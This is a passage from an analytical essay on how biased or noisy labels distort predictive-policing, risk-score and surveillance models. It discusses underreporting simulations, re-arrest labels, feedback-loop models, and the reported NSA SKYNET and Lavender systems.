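The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched the survey's victimisation rates, then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its real reporting rate. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Both models resembled PredPol's, in which each crime temporarily raises the forecast for nearby places. The artificial crimes came from the same kind of model, so a poor choice of model could not explain the errors. The city was divided into cells of one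 square kilometre, and every day each model picked the 50 cells with the highest expected crime as "hotspots".

The model trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number of hotspots. The model trained on reports gave Usaquén 20% of the hotspots it should have had, and Kennedy 126%. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model would select it as a hotspot. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes in each cell, produced similar errors.

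Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. Most of the districts they display then received closer to the right number of hotspots, but often in the wrong cells. Suppose two cells in Usaquén have ten crimes each. With 13% reporting, one might by chance have three reports and the other none. Dividing by 0.13 turns these into estimates of 23 crimes and zero. The correction can't recover crimes in a cell with no reports, and it magnifies chance differences between cells.

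These results come from simulated crimes, and reporting rates are higher in the United States, where victims reported 63% of robberies and 61% of aggravated assaults in 2018. But they reported only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults, so American data would also overrepresent some crimes. The direction of the bias between neighbourhoods is hard to guess. One American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairs. A correction that assumed Black neighbourhoods always report less would therefore adjust the data in the wrong direction.

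Police also influence which victims' reports enter the data, because a complaint becomes a record only if an officer accepts it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research from Kensington in which police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. The paper still combines reporting and recording into one rate, because local police almost never release the information needed to separate them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models patrols in Baltimore, uses a single reporting rate for all neighbourhoods and lists this as a limitation.

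Reporting rates can also change over time. In *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a model of crime policy in Bolivia, the chance that a victim goes to the police depends partly on trust in institutions. A reform that makes police more trustworthy can therefore increase recorded crime while actual crime stays the same. Software trained on the records would send more patrols to the places where the reform had increased trust.

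Even if victims reported every crime, their reports could not fully replace arrest records. Drug sales rarely have a victim who would report them, so reports are missing where arrests are least reliable. A burglary victim can usually say where the crime happened but not who did it, so reports can replace arrests in software that scores places, but much less often in software that scores people.

### How re-arrest became the label

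Risk scores for bail and sentencing are of the second kind. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, but no one keeps a record of that. Developers instead check whether police arrested past defendants again within a fixed period, such as two years. Arrest records suit this purpose because police already keep them, and the names and dates let developers follow one person over time.

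The usual alternatives to using arrests as the label are a new conviction or a return to prison. Convictions should exclude some false arrests, because a court has considered the evidence or the defendant has pleaded guilty. But a conviction takes more steps than an arrest, and some guilty people drop out at each one, for instance because a witness doesn't appear. A developer who switches from arrests to convictions is likely to get fewer false positives and more missed offenders. A return to prison can also follow a breach of parole rules that isn't a crime.

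To illustrate their warning about giving a model more information, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. In the invented example above, police make one correct arrest for about every ten drug sales in Eastside and every forty in Westside. If both people have one arrest, the person from Eastside has probably sold drugs less often. But police are more likely to arrest that person again, so a model that knows the neighbourhood will give the Eastside resident the higher risk score. Leaving the neighbourhood out would predict behaviour better, provided that the neighbourhood itself has little effect on whether people offend.

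Developers also usually test a score against re-arrest. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often. A common reply was that these gaps follow from a higher re-arrest rate among Black defendants. In 2020, Fogliato and colleagues asked what would happen if the two groups had actually reoffended at the same rate and police had failed to catch some of the white defendants. For that to be true, 12% of white defendants would have to be reoffenders who were not caught. Under most assumptions about which scores those people had received, the racial gaps in errors grew. The calculation assumes that police caught every Black defendant who reoffended and arrested nobody falsely, so it can't establish the true gaps, but it does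 show how much the conclusion depends on the label.

The same problem can mislead someone who tries to make a score fairer. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found that its risk tool appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk, because police re-arrested fewer of them than the tool predicted. The tool may have been wrong about them. But if police missed more of the white offenders who reoffended, the predictions could have been about right, and lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrests would have made the scores less accurate.

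## What a model learns from over-labelled data

A model trained on the customs file estimates the chance that officers *recorded* a traveller as a smuggler, but the agency wants to know the chance that the traveller *is* one. The difference between the two depends on how often officers record innocent travellers as smugglers and how often they miss real smugglers.

### From the true rate to the recorded rate

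Let η(x) be the true rate among travellers with features x, for example the share of 20-year-olds on a certain route who are smuggling. A positive record can arise in two ways. Officers may catch a smuggler, which has probability (1 − β)η(x), or they may flag an innocent traveller, which has probability α(1 − η(x)). The sum of the two simplifies to

recorded rate = α + (1 − α − β) × η(x).

With enough data, the scores of a well-fitted model approach this recorded rate.

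Suppose first that α is 5% and β is 20% for every kind of traveller. The recorded rate is then 5% plus three-quarters of the true rate.

| True rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 80% |

Six in ten positives in the customs file are false, but these errors do not change the order in which the model ranks travellers. If the agency has enough staff to search 100 travellers a day, it can search the 100 with the highest scores, and they will be the same people it would have picked with perfect labels.

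However, the scores themselves are wrong. A traveller with a 10% chance of smuggling is ten times as risky as one with a 1% chance, but has a score only about twice as high. An agency that searched everyone with a score of 5% or more would search every traveller in the airport. Someone who knew α and β could invert the formula to recover the true rates.

Heavier over-labelling also makes the order harder to learn. If α and β were both 40%, the same two travellers would have recorded rates of 42% and 40.2%, and the developer would need far more records to tell them apart. When α and β add up to 100%, the recorded rate no longer depends on the true rate. For the bank that reports every transfer, α is 100% and β is zero, so a model trained on its reports would give every customer the same score. If the sum exceeds 100%, the ranking reverses, because officers are more likely to flag an innocent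 traveller than a smuggler.

### Two groups with the same true rate

Officers are rarely equally careful with everyone. Suppose a file covers two groups of 50,000 people, each with 500 people who should be flagged. Officers miss 20% of those people in both groups, but they wrongly flag 0.5% of the innocent people in the first group and 2% in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
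| True positives | 500 | 500 |
| True positives recorded | 400 | 400 |
| False positives recorded | 248 | 990 |
| Total recorded positives | 648 | 1,390 |
| Label precision | 62% | 29% |
| Recorded rate | 1.3% | 2.8% |

The officers correctly label at least 98% of the innocent people in each group. A model trained on their records will still learn to rate the second group as about twice as risky as the first, even though the two are equally risky.

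Testing the model won't reveal the mistake. If the developers hold back a fifth of the file, they will have 10,000 people from each group, with about 130 recorded positives in the first and 278 in the second. These rates match the model's predictions of 1.3% and 2.8%. A model that correctly gave both groups the same score would do worse on this test, so the developers would probably reject it.

If group membership were the only feature, an agency that searched the people with the highest scores would search only the second group. It would find as many true positives as by searching people at random, but every innocent person it searched would come from the second group. With more features, the over-labelling would also make the agency catch fewer people. Suppose some members of the first group travel a route where the true rate is 2%. Their recorded rate is 2.1%, so the model ranks them below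 an average member of the second group, who is half as risky. Someone in the first group needs a true rate of about 2.9% to get the same score as someone in the second group with a true rate of 1%.

The distortion is this large because true positives are rare. If 30% of each group were truly positive, the same officers would produce recorded rates of about 24% and 25%, and few people would notice the difference. A bias that hardly affects a model predicting re-arrest could therefore determine most of the ranking in a model predicting terrorism.

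### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

One remedy is to delete the column that records each person's group. If nothing else in the file reveals the group, everyone in the example gets a score of about 2%. That is too high, but it is the same for both groups, and the average squared gap between score and true rate falls by about a third. But if the two groups tend to live in different places or fly with different airlines, the model can recover much of the difference from those features.

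Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a more general rule for when to leave out a feature. Leaving it out will generally improve predictions of the true state if, among people who are alike in every other feature the model uses, the feature goes up with the proxy label but down with the true state, or the other way round. Their theorem also covers a feature that affects the proxy but has no relation to the true state, as in the two-group example. The problem doesn't arise if α and β are the same for everyone, because each feature then has the same kind of relation to the recorded label as to the true state, only weaker.

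One study used data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted re-arrest from a person's age and number of past arrests. A second model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows which of these people actually committed another offence, so the researchers simulated that outcome under various assumptions about how the district related to offending.

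The smaller model predicted the simulated offences better when people arrested in heavily policed districts were assumed to be less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. The larger model did better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to reoffend. So the experiment doesn't show whether a developer should include the district. Someone who believes that conditions in heavily policed areas lead people to reoffend could use the same method to defend including it.

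Their second test used health data, which included a measure much closer to the true state. Hospitals use commercial tools to pick patients for extra care, and these tools often predict medical spending as a proxy for medical need. White patients tend to have better access to care, so their care costs more than that of equally ill Black patients. The researchers trained two models to predict spending, one on 150 features that included past spending and demographics, and the other on 128 features that described only current health. They then checked how many of the patients chosen by each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

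The smaller model found more of these patients however many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients. The data were a synthetic copy of real records, made to protect privacy. A count of chronic diseases also doesn't measure health exactly, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Even so, this is better evidence than the simulated offences, because the researchers didn't have to invent the outcome.

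Past spending partly records how much attention the health system has already given a patient. The equivalent in an agency's file might be the number of times officers have stopped a traveller before. A developer could reasonably distrust such a feature, but it may also be one of the most informative in the file. Without some cases whose true state is known, it is hard to tell whether the feature does more to bias the model or to improve its predictions.

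### Officers who upgrade crimes

Forecasts for places rather than people can go wrong in a similar way. Brantingham's *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* examines what happens when officers record a crime as more or less serious than it was. Brantingham co-founded PredPol and so has a stake in how well predictive policing software works with bad data.

Brantingham assumes that a biased officer acts against the interests of whoever the officer is dealing with. The officer may downgrade a burglary to vandalism when dealing with the victim, or upgrade a trespass to burglary when dealing with a suspect. For a model that forecasts burglaries, downgrading adds to the miss rate and upgrading adds false positives. Brantingham expects downgrading to be much more common, because police learn of most crimes from the public. This reasoning is less convincing for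 drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves.

The forecasting model works like the one in the Bogotá simulation, in which each crime temporarily raises the forecast:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is a constant background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, ω determines how quickly they follow, and the sum covers every earlier crime, each occurring at a time tᵢ. Brantingham simulated crime in a place with known values of μ, θ and ω, and chose a run with 620 crimes. He then removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes at random to imitate downgrading, or added the same percentages to imitate upgrading, and estimated the three values again from the altered data.

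Removing crimes from the data mostly lowered the estimated background rate. Adding crimes raised that rate, but also lowered the estimate of how many crimes each crime triggers, which Brantingham had not expected. The added crimes fell at random times, so they filled the gaps between clusters and made the clusters less distinct.

In Brantingham's simulations, false positives distorted the estimates at a lower level than misses did. Brantingham judged the size of each effect against the normal variation between simulations that had no false records. The effects of downgrading mostly stayed within that range unless about 20% of the crimes were missing, while the effects of upgrading began to stand out once the added crimes exceeded about 5%.

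Upgrading below 5% may still do harm. Chance variation differs from place to place and tends to cancel out, but officers who upgrade crimes throughout a district push every estimate there in the same direction. Suppose each place's estimate varies by 10% through chance. A 5% rise from upgraded crimes would be too small to notice at any one place, but the average across 100 places would vary by only 1% through chance, so the rise would be obvious. A district-wide bias of that size could affect where patrols go even if no single forecast looked unusual.

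The effect of upgraded crimes also depends on where a place ranks. If police send patrols to the 20 places with the highest forecasts, a few upgraded crimes make no difference to the top-ranked place, which would get a patrol anyway. But as Brantingham points out, they may be enough to move the place ranked 21st onto the patrol list.

Brantingham also concedes that random errors are unrealistic and that the results might be quite different if officers upgraded crimes in clusters. If officers everywhere upgraded the same share of crimes, the ranking of places would stay the same, much as the ranking of travellers did when α and β were constant. The simulations covered one place at a time, so they did not test the more damaging case in which officers upgrade crimes in some neighbourhoods but not others.

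### When biased searches lower a group's scores

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, describe conditions under which biased police work produces a model with the opposite bias. In their setup, officers search a pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband seems high enough, and they use a lower cut-off for Black pedestrians. The officers judge that chance partly from things that never reach the database, such as how the person behaves.

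Suppose that half the people in each of two groups seem nervous. Of the nervous people, 20% carry contraband, compared with 4% of the calm people, so the true rate in both groups is 12%. Police search only the nervous people in the first group, but they are so biased against the second group that they search everyone in it. The developer's file does not show who seemed nervous, and the developer can choose among three labels.

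| What the model predicts | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband, using only people police searched | 20% | 12% |
| Whether police search the person | 50% | 100% |
| Whether police search the person and find contraband, counting everyone else as zero | 10% | 12% |

A model trained on the first label gives the *lower* score to the group that police are biased against. That score is correct, but the model overestimates the other group's risk because it learned only from that group's nervous members. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal", and they prove that under their assumptions, more bias against a group never raises the group's scores when this label is used. With either of the other two labels, more bias never lowers the group's scores.

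They illustrated the result with New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013. They took stops in which police had searched someone and treated some of the searches as if they had never happened, to simulate different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on the results of the remaining searches placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there.

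The reversal also depends on which features the model is given. If the developer leaves out race and the remaining features don't reveal it, the gap between the groups' average scores can move in either direction. A lower score than unbiased police would have produced isn't necessarily fair, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether it is.

They also assume that the label is correct whenever police search someone, which they say excludes officers who fabricate evidence against Black people or ignore evidence against white people. Suppose that, in the example, officers falsely record contraband for some innocent members of the second group but none of the first. Once the second group's false-label rate passes about 9%, its recorded rate rises above 20% and the reversal disappears. For a physical object such as a gun, this would take misconduct on a very large scale, but an officer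 can falsely write that someone admitted to being in a gang without producing any object.

Most of the records discussed so far don't fit the first row of the table. A watchlist entry or gang designation records an official's decision, so a model trained on such records predicts those decisions, as in the second row. Arrest files usually resemble the third row, because people whom police never investigated count as negatives. The customs agency could use the first label if its officers opened every suitcase they flagged and wrote down what they found. It would also have to leave the travellers they waved through out of the training data rather than record them as innocent.

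### The NSA's search for couriers

In 2012, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was testing a program called SKYNET, which analysed phone records from Pakistan to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. Edward Snowden leaked slides about it, which appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). According to the slides, the analysts had only seven positive labels, each a pair of phone and SIM identifiers that belonged to a known courier.

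The analysts hid one pair at a time, trained a model on the other six, and compared the hidden pair's scores with those of 100,000 randomly chosen phones. At a cut-off that missed half the couriers, the model flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts reasonably assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. If 100 of the roughly 55 million phones in the data from Pakistan belonged to couriers, the sample would have only about a one in six chance of including any of them.

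With a false alarm rate of 0.18%, the model would wrongly flag 99,000 of 55 million phones. If there were 100 couriers, a miss rate of 50% means it would correctly flag 50 of them. That miss rate is very uncertain, since a test on seven cases can hardly distinguish 50% from 25% or 75%.

To get more positive examples, the analysts searched the agency's own reports for the word "courier" and collected the phone numbers in them. They dropped landlines and kept numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these numbers to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones across the whole population. If the model still found 50 of 100 couriers, about 1% of the people it flagged would be couriers.

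The new labels were much weaker than the original seven. A phone number in a report about a courier could belong to the courier's cousin or taxi driver. The filter also made the label depend on a feature, because people who appeared in a report became positives only if they travelled a lot. In the formula, α was higher for frequent travellers. If the analysts also counted the new numbers as positives when they tested the model, some of the improvement may have come from the filter, since people chosen for unusual travel are easy to distinguish from random phone users.

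Of the 500 phones with the highest scores, the agency already had 21 under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The analysts also took this as a sign, in their slides, that the work was "on the right track". The overlap does show that the model was picking up something the agency was interested in, but surveillance is the agency's own label and is weak evidence of whether someone is a courier. An accompanying article by The Intercept (2015) reports that the high-scoring phones included some that the NSA attributed to members of Pakistan's intelligence service, and one whose owner it described only as "Sikh Extremist".

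The highest-scoring phone that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his travel and calls for that work could easily have resembled a courier's. He already had a terrorist watchlist number, and the slide described him as a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" was not, and the NSA declined to explain the designation. The model's result counted as correct when checked against the watchlist. If Zaidan's account is correct, the model and the watchlist were both wrong about him, and their agreement made both look more reliable.

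Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) relays an Ars Technica report that the program may have mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis. A cut-off that misses half the couriers would produce that many errors, but the analysts may have looked only at the few hundred highest scores. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told SC Magazine that the NSA had chosen a good algorithm but trained it on too little data, which was also unrepresentative, and hadn't tested the model adequately. Another expert expected that human analysts made the final decisions. American forces have often used phone data to help choose targets for drone strikes, but the slides describe preliminary results and don't show that anyone was killed because of a SKYNET score.

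### Israel's Lavender

The most serious allegations about loose labels concern Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to choose people in Gaza to kill. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described it in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, summarises their account and notes that Fortune could not verify it.

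The officers said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from photos, phone data and social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many of those characteristics they shared. At one point, its list of potential targets reportedly included as many as 37,000 people.

The Israeli army (IDF) denies this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to predict who is a terrorist. By its account, Lavender is only a database that helps analysts compare intelligence from different sources. In a separate statement, it said it was "completely false" that such tools choose targets autonomously or that the army uses them to strike unlawfully. If Lavender makes no predictions, it has no training labels that could be wrong, though a database can also contain false entries.

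The officers said that the training data included some civil defence workers. Rescue workers in Gaza may well share phone contacts and movements with militants, for instance because both deal with officials of the Hamas-run government or go to places that Israel has just bombed. If the officers are right and the army labelled some of these workers as militants, false labels were more common among people who behave like rescue workers, and the model would have given high scores to other rescue workers too. A test that used the same labels would have counted those scores as correct.

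The officers also said that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. This probably means that about nine in ten people on the list were militants. If it meant that the system classified 90% of Gaza's residents correctly, the system would be less accurate than one that never flagged anyone. With 37,000 militants in a population of 2.3 million, that system would be right about 98% of people. On the more likely reading, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants, but that depends on whom the army counted as a militant. If the people who checked the system accepted civil defence workers as correct matches, the true error rate was above 10%. According to the report, as quoted by Common Dreams, some people on the list were not members of Hamas's military wing.

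Pressure for more names could have raised the error rate further. In a Ynetnews account, an intelligence officer recalled that superiors "were always pressuring us" to provide more targets. When people are scored from 1 to 100, the easiest way to lengthen the list is to lower the cut-off. The people this adds are probably more likely to be innocent than those already on the list, so an accuracy figure from before the change would no longer apply.

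How many of these errors led to deaths depends on what officers did with each name. The army says that its analysts must examine every target independently. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* relays the claim that officers spent about 20 seconds on each decision, and according to Meyer they mostly confirmed that the target was a man. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible, and argues that such a tool could be a useful starting point if enough analysts then investigated each person. The army may have required proper investigations, and officers under pressure may have skipped them. Checking that a target is male would remove women the system had flagged by mistake, but it would not catch a male rescue worker the army had wrongly labelled as a militant.

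## How predictions shape the next round of records

Suppose the police department in the Eastside and Westside example uses the model trained on its drug arrests to decide where officers patrol. The model rates Eastside as four times as risky, so the department sends four-fifths of its patrols there. Officers then make about four-fifths of their arrests in Eastside because that is where most of them patrol. The department adds the new arrests to the data and retrains the model, which again rates Eastside as four times as risky.

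This loop does harm without making the data any worse. The ratio stays at four to one, so each year's records seem to confirm the previous year's. Under other conditions the ratio can grow or shrink, depending mainly on how patrols change what police record.

### Drawing balls from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, say red for Eastside and black for Westside. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_E in Eastside or λ_W in Westside, and after a find adds one more ball of the same colour. If the urn holds n_E red and n_W black balls, the chance that the next ball added is red is

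n_E λ_E / (n_E λ_E + n_W λ_W).

So the next record depends on past records as well as on crime. Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Days without a find leave the urn unchanged, so we can skip them. Five finds might go like this:

| Find | Red and black balls before | Chance that the find is in Eastside | Where it happens | Balls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
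| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | Eastside | 2 and 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | Eastside | 3 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 75% | Westside | 3 and 2 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 60% | Eastside | 4 and 2 |
| 5 | 4 and 2 | 67% | Eastside | 5 and 2 |

Purely by luck, the officer now has a 71% chance of going to Eastside each day. The first find moved that chance by 17 percentage points. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a find moves it by less than a tenth of a point, so the split hardly changes.

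If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols in Eastside is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters n_E and n_W, the numbers of balls at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to one area. With ten of each, Eastside has a 95% chance of ending up with between about 29% and 71% of patrols. With the 140 and 35 arrests from the example, that range is roughly 74% to 86%. A long history reduces the effect of early luck, but it also makes the old pattern of patrols permanent. If the department instead chose where to patrol each day by tossing a fair coin, it would eventually learn that the two areas had the same crime rate.

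### When one area has slightly more crime

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to Eastside and 11% of visits to Westside. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer will eventually go only to Westside. A visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, each added ball makes another visit there more likely, and nothing in the model offsets this.

Westside could take a very long time to catch up, however. In this urn, the Westside count grows roughly in proportion to the Eastside count raised to the power 1.1. Starting from 140 records in Eastside and 35 in Westside, Westside would draw level only when each area had about 147 million records. Over any period that matters to a police department, the old patrol pattern would outweigh a difference of one percentage point.

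The drift is faster when the gap is wider and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. They gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate software that trains only on recent crimes. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the first area moved towards 100%, although that area had 57% of the two areas' drug incidents.

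Ensign and colleagues assume that an area with 57% of the crime should get 57% of the patrols. A department that only wanted to find as many crimes as possible with one patrol would do best to send it to the busier area every day. But it would then get no patrol data from the quieter area and might not notice if crime there rose.

Reports from the public weaken the loop, because they depend less on patrols. Suppose reports count as much as patrol finds and both follow the true crime rates, λ₁ and λ₂. The first area's share of patrols, x, settles where new records arrive in the same proportion as the old ones:

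x = λ₁(1 + x) / [λ₁(1 + x) + λ₂(2 − x)].

For the two Oakland areas, x is about 60%, three percentage points above the correct share. This error is much smaller than that of sending every patrol to one area, but this result depends on victims in both areas being equally likely to report crimes, which was not the case in Bogotá.

### Discounting what police went looking for

Suppose the officer makes 900 visits to Eastside and 100 to Westside, again with rates of 10% and 11%. The visits produce 90 records from Eastside and 11 from Westside, so Eastside looks about eight times as bad. To correct this, Ensign and colleagues discard each find with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to its area. On average, the department keeps a tenth of Eastside's 90 records, or 9, and nine-tenths of Westside's 11, or 9.9. The ratio is now 10 to 11, which matches the actual rates.

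An officer who finds a crime draws a second ball from the urn and adds a new ball only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. If x is Eastside's share of the balls, each round adds on average x(1 − x)λ_E red balls and (1 − x)xλ_W black ones. Both expressions contain the factor x(1 − x), so the urn gains red and black balls in proportion to the crime rates λ_E and λ_W.

The method throws away about 82 of the 101 records. A department could instead keep them all and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, as survey researchers do when they sample some groups more heavily than others. That gives 90/0.9 = 100 for Eastside and 11/0.1 = 110 for Westside. But each Westside record then counts nine times as much as an Eastside one, so a couple of lucky finds there can distort the estimate.

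A department can apply the correction without access to a vendor's code, because it changes only the data that goes into the software. Ensign and colleagues tested it with PredPol's published forecasting formula in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The split of patrols varied widely from run to run without the correction, but fluctuated around the right value with it, though still with a lot of noise. They discounted only what patrols had found, not what residents reported, so a department would need to know the source of each record.

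The correction also assumes that officers record crime at its true rate wherever they go. Suppose both areas have crime on 10% of visits, but officers in Eastside write up a false offence on another 5%. The corrected data will settle at a ratio of 15 to 10, and Eastside will get 60% of the patrols. Discounting can adjust for where officers went, but it can't detect false records or estimate crime in an area that no patrol visits. Ensign and colleagues tested only two areas at a time, and they concede that their solution may fail if reports and finds don't follow the true crime rate.

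### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known study of the loop is Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared police records of drug crime in Oakland with an estimate that did not come from the police. They built an artificial population that matched the city's demographics, then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each grid square took drugs.

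One map showed drug arrests clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. The other map showed estimated drug use spread across the whole city, mostly following population density.

Lum and Isaac then applied PredPol's formula to the police records to find which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. The formula would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups. This disparity came from the existing records alone, since the simulated patrols had not yet added any crimes to them.

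A simulation of the loop added 20% to the crimes observed in each flagged square and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap between forecasts for flagged and unflagged squares grew wider than in the run without the extra crimes. Because the 20% was assumed, not measured, the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city.

One objection from critics was that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that most drug use happens indoors, often at home, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than selling. This is a reasonable defence of the broad pattern. But an estimate built from national survey data would miss a local cluster of drug use that demographics don't predict, so the true gap between the maps could be smaller.

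Another objection was that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. A company representative told Mic in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that PredPol excludes it because police can enforce drug laws selectively. HRDAG responded that Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare police data with a health survey, and that their argument applies to any unrepresentative police data. Still, because PredPol excludes drug crime, the 200-fold gap is a poor guide to the company's own product. The experiment was also never run for real in Oakland. Motherboard's *minority retort why oakland police turned down predictive policing* reports that the city's police rejected the technology.

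### Whether the data or the model is to blame

Predictive policing software can skew a city's crime records even if they start out accurate. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) simulated crimes scattered at random over a grid of 1,600 cells. Police recorded a baseline of about 30% of crimes in every cell, and a larger share where PredPol's formula forecast more crime. A cell that happened to have a few more crimes than its neighbours got a higher forecast, so police recorded more of its later crimes and the forecast rose again. This loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the cells had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although crime was still random.

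Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop even when the data are unbiased. But when they stopped police patrols from adding records, the same model correctly found no hotspots. They also saw no separation when patrols raised the recording rate only slightly. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* objects that removing the patrols' records changes the data, not the model, and so can't show that the model was at fault.

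Akpinar and colleagues attributed the bias to the data, because unequal reporting by victims in their Bogotá simulation skewed the predictions of two quite different models. Patrols added no records in that simulation, so its result is compatible with the finding that patrols can bias later data even when the original records are accurate. Unequal reporting can bias a forecast from the first day. A department that cleaned up its old records would therefore correct that initial bias, but not the bias that patrols add afterwards.

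*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) used artificial crimes like those in the Bogotá study but added patrols that discover crime. The study tried 105 combinations of assumptions, with police discovering 80–100% of crimes in hotspots and 20–50% elsewhere. On average, its measure of unequal treatment between districts rose from under 1% at the start to about 22% at the end. The discovery rate outside the hotspots explained 69% of the variation in how much inequality grew, compared with about 5% for the rate inside them.

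This suggests police could weaken the loop by keeping some patrols away from the hotspots. But the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers varied the outside rate by a factor of 2.5 and the inside rate by only 1.25. Varying the inside rate more might have made it look more important.

### Compared with ordinary hot-spot policing

Police sent patrols to crime hotspots long before PredPol, and simpler maps can create feedback loops too. The Baltimore simulation compared PredPol with maps of where crime was densest over the past month or the past year. It used the city's real crime records and ran for 300 days from January 2019. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the same neighbourhood, and two had a 75% chance between them. The researchers tried eight settings, covering every combination of 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports from the public, and all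 crimes or only aggravated assaults.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average share of police in five settings, and in police relative to crime in six.

However, PredPol's advantage seemed to be shrinking. Inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map and in three under the one-year map. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six settings. A city that tested PredPol for a few months might choose it over a simpler map that would work better after several years.

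The direction of the racial bias depended on the crimes in the data. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but in most settings they drifted towards White ones when it covered all crimes. With all crimes included, the places PredPol most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. Some of the apparent gains in racial fairness came from such drifts. Patrols that move from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's will at some point be split equally between them, and the simulation may have ended before the split became unequal again.

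The simulation treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes, so any bias in them appears as a real difference in crime. It also assumes that patrols never prevent a crime. If they do, sending more patrols to an area can reduce the number of crimes recorded there, which lowers later predictions for that area.

### What happened with real patrols

All these loops are simulated, even where the crime records were real. The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used the trial to examine arrests by race in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

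Officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet by 500 feet. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, and the officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes.

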